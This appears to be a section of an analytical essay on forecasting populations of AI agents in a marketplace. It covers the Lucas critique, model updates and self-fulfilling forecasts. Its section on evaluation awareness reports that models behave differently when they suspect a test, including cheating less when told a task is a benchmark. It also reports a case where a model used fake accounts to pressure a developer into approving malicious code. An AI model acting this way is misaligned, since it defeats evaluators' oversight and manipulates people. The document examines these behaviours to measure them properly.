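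Suppose the marketplace offers discounts on randomly chosen days, one day in five on average. Agents buy with a probability of 10% on ordinary days and 30% on discount days. The operator then announces that discounts will come every fifth day. The fitted rule predicts no change in average purchases, because discounts are as frequent as before. But agents that read the announcement can wait for the next discount, so the probability of buying on an ordinary day may fall well below 10%.

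The announcement does not change the language model's weights. The fitted rule fails because its only input was today's discount, while the agents also respond to what they expect tomorrow. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) argues that economic models in general can also fail for reasons unrelated to expectations. The fitted rule could fail in this way if, for example, owners rewrote their agents' instructions after a month of high fees.

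The problem is less serious for small, temporary changes. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) discusses an argument that the public may take a long time to notice a modest change in policy, so forecasts based on past behaviour can remain useful for a while. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) similarly distinguishes a disturbance within a stable regime from a change that leads people to adopt new decision rules.

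AI agents may notice a change much sooner than the public, because an operator's announcement can appear in their prompts. A two-day trial of a higher fee therefore measures only how agents respond to a two-day fee, which some may avoid by postponing their trades. To forecast the effect of a permanent fee, the operator should tell the agents in the trial that it is permanent and run the trial long enough for them and their owners to adjust.

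### Does representing adaptation solve the problem?

Some modellers reply that agent-based models can answer the Lucas critique because their simulated agents can adapt to a new policy. *Large Population Models* (Chopra, 2025) describes a simulation of 8.4 million New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic. A behaviour function determines each person's decisions, such as whether to isolate, from their current state and surroundings. If a stimulus payment changes someone's finances, their decisions can change too, and the simulation tracks the effects on infections and employment. Chopra argues that such models capture how interventions change decision rules.

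*On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024), which Chopra also worked on, uses language models to simulate how groups of similar people behave. It reports that these simulations forecast infections and unemployment with smaller errors than those using the other kinds of agent it tested. This is useful evidence that adaptation matters, but the language model may have read about the pandemic used in the test during training, so the result is weaker evidence about untried policies.

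*ADAGE* (2025) accepts that agent-based models with fixed rules are open to the Lucas critique. Its simulated agents instead learn rules that depend on their environment, while a second layer of the model adjusts the environment in response. The two layers form a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and the followers respond. This improves on fixed rules if the modeller knows what the agents are trying to achieve, but the modeller would have to guess if the agents' instructions were hidden.

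A model that includes adaptation can predict behaviour under a new policy only if the rule for adapting survives the change. Suppose marketplace agents estimate the normal price, and past records show that their estimate moves 20% of the way towards the current price each day. If a new fee raises the price from $100 to $110, a model with this rule predicts that the estimate will rise to $102 after one day and about $105 after three. But an agent that reads an announcement of the fee may raise its estimate to $110 immediately. The 20% rate came from a period when price changes were unannounced, so it depended on those conditions.

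If a modeller adds a rule for how behaviour adapts, that rule may also change under new conditions. Chopra notes that "pandemic fatigue" made people less willing to follow health measures over time. A modeller can include fatigue, but then has to estimate how quickly it builds up, and a new policy could change that rate. Every such model has to hold something fixed, and the modeller needs evidence that it will stay fixed.

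*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) argues that simulations that keep the language model are less exposed to the critique because their agents can reason about a change instead of following a programmed rule. This requires the model to reason as people would if the simulated agents stand in for people. In a population of AI agents, the operator can put the new policy into the prompts of the agents that will face it and record their answers, which measures their response to the announcement instead of extrapolating from old records. A surrogate fitted only to answers from before the change lacks this advantage. The queries also can't show how owners will change their instructions, or what the agents will do after weeks of experience with the new policy.

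### When the language model changes

Even a response measured under the right conditions describes only one version of the language model. Suppose marketplace agents have no leaning towards either contract (*h* = 0) and follow the majority with a strength of β = 0.9, just below the threshold of 1 for sustaining a majority. If a provider then releases an update that raises β to 1.2, the fixed-point equation has stable solutions at *m* ≈ 0.66 and *m* ≈ −0.66. The population moves to a split of about 83 to 17, and which contract gets the larger share depends on chance.

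With 4,000 agents, random variation before the update typically produces an imbalance of about 0.05, or a split of 52.5 to 47.5. From there, the population would reach 80 to 20 after each agent had reconsidered about 18 times. An update that raised β by the same amount, but from 0.6 to 0.9, would have left the population evenly split.

A gradual rollout may not have a gradual effect. If a fraction *f* of the agents has the new version, the average β is 0.9 + 0.3*f*, which exceeds 1 once more than a third of the agents have it. If half of them had it, the population would settle at about 68 to 32.

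The change in a single agent's answers would be much harder to see. An agent told that everyone else uses contract A would choose it about 86% of the time before the update and 92% after. With 200 queries of each version, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so an operator could easily miss the change. With 1,000 queries of each, the standard error falls to 1.4 points.

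The operator should therefore keep a standard set of prompts and repeat it after every update, with enough queries to detect changes that matter for the population. Since providers don't always announce updates, a cheap hourly check like the one by Chauvin and colleagues could show when to repeat the full measurement. A forecast that extends beyond the next likely update should be a range, because a single number would hide the uncertainty. If β could plausibly be between 0.8 and 1.3 after the update, the forecast would range from an even split to about 88 to 12.

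### Agents that suspect they are being tested

Querying the agents avoids several of these limits, but only if they respond to a test as they would in deployment. AI researchers call a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested *evaluation awareness*.

Anthropic's most recent models show a good deal of evaluation awareness. The company announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 as versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the results for Claude Mythos 5.2 in Anthropic's system card, which describes how the company tested the model. In 43% of the transcripts from automated behavioural audits, signals inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36%, 35%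 and 32% for three earlier Claude models.

According to cheema, Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety, but its system card gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changes behaviour. A modeller therefore knows that some measured responses may be distorted, but not by how much or in which direction. Asking the agent whether it suspects a test would not resolve this uncertainty. In the June 2026 system card for the earlier Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that the model did not always state its awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

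A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with or without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. It still illustrates a second problem, which is that the effect of the same line can change sharply between consecutive versions of a model.

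Better behaviour in tests can also have more than one explanation. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether they did so because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Both explanations fit the test results, but they imply different behaviour when a model does not suspect a test.

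If an agent may act differently when it suspects a test, its test results give only a range for how often it breaks contracts when it does not. Suppose an agent breaks a contract in 20% of test queries and suspects a test in 40% of them. If suspicion has no effect, the rate without suspicion is also 20%. If the agent never breaks a contract when it suspects a test, all the violations come from the other 60% of queries, and the rate there is 0.20/0.60, or 33%. If it breaks contracts only when it suspects a test, the rate without suspicion is zero. The modeller should therefore report a range of 0% to 33%, or 20% to 33% if there is good reason to think suspicion never makes violations more likely. More queries of the same kind would not narrow either range.

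It is unclear how far this problem extends to the responses that matter most in population models. The evidence above concerns cheating and other misconduct, where a model has an obvious reason to behave differently if its input looks like a test. It may have no such reason when choosing between two contracts. However, a bare prompt listing 50 agents with random names looks much more like a test than a real marketplace page does.

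Experiments in the deployment are again the best remedy. The operator can randomly vary the order of real offers and compare the agents' choices with their answers to test prompts about the same situations. If the choices and answers agree, the test prompts are probably good enough to predict similar decisions. Agents may also suspect a test during ordinary work, but that suspicion is then part of the behaviour the operator wants to predict.

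### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can make it wrong, because agents may respond to it. Suppose the marketplace's model correctly predicts a price of $120 next week if nobody sees the forecast. The operator publishes it, and sellers bring more stock to profit from the high price. For every dollar by which the published forecast exceeds the usual price of $100, the extra stock lowers the actual price by 50 cents. The actual price is then 120 − 0.5 × 20 = $110, which is $10 below the forecast.

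The operator could look for a forecast that remains correct after the agents react to it. If *x* is the published price, it has to satisfy

*x* = 120 − 0.5(*x* − 100),

which gives *x* ≈ $113.33. Finding this number requires knowing how strongly agents respond to published forecasts, and records from before the first publication contain no information about that.

When agents follow one another, publishing a forecast can make it come true. Suppose agents have β = 1.5 and no leaning toward either contract, and treat the published forecast as the current balance of opinion. A forecast that 93% will use contract A would then be accurate, and so would a forecast that 93% will use contract B. The accuracy of the published forecast would therefore not be evidence that the model could have predicted the winning contract without influencing the outcome.

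Acting on a forecast without publishing it can have a similar effect. If the operator cuts fees whenever its model predicts a quiet week, agents may learn to hold back trades until the next cut. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* describes the same concern about central banks, where people who notice a systematic pattern in policy surprises will include it in their expectations.

To test a model's accuracy, the operator should hide its forecasts from the agents and from the staff who set fees until the outcome is known. If the operator plans to publish forecasts regularly, it can at first publish them only in randomly chosen weeks and compare prices in those weeks with prices in the other weeks. The difference measures how agents react to the forecasts, and the operator can then include that reaction in the model. The operator will have to measure it again if agents come to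 trust the forecasts more or less than they did during the trial.
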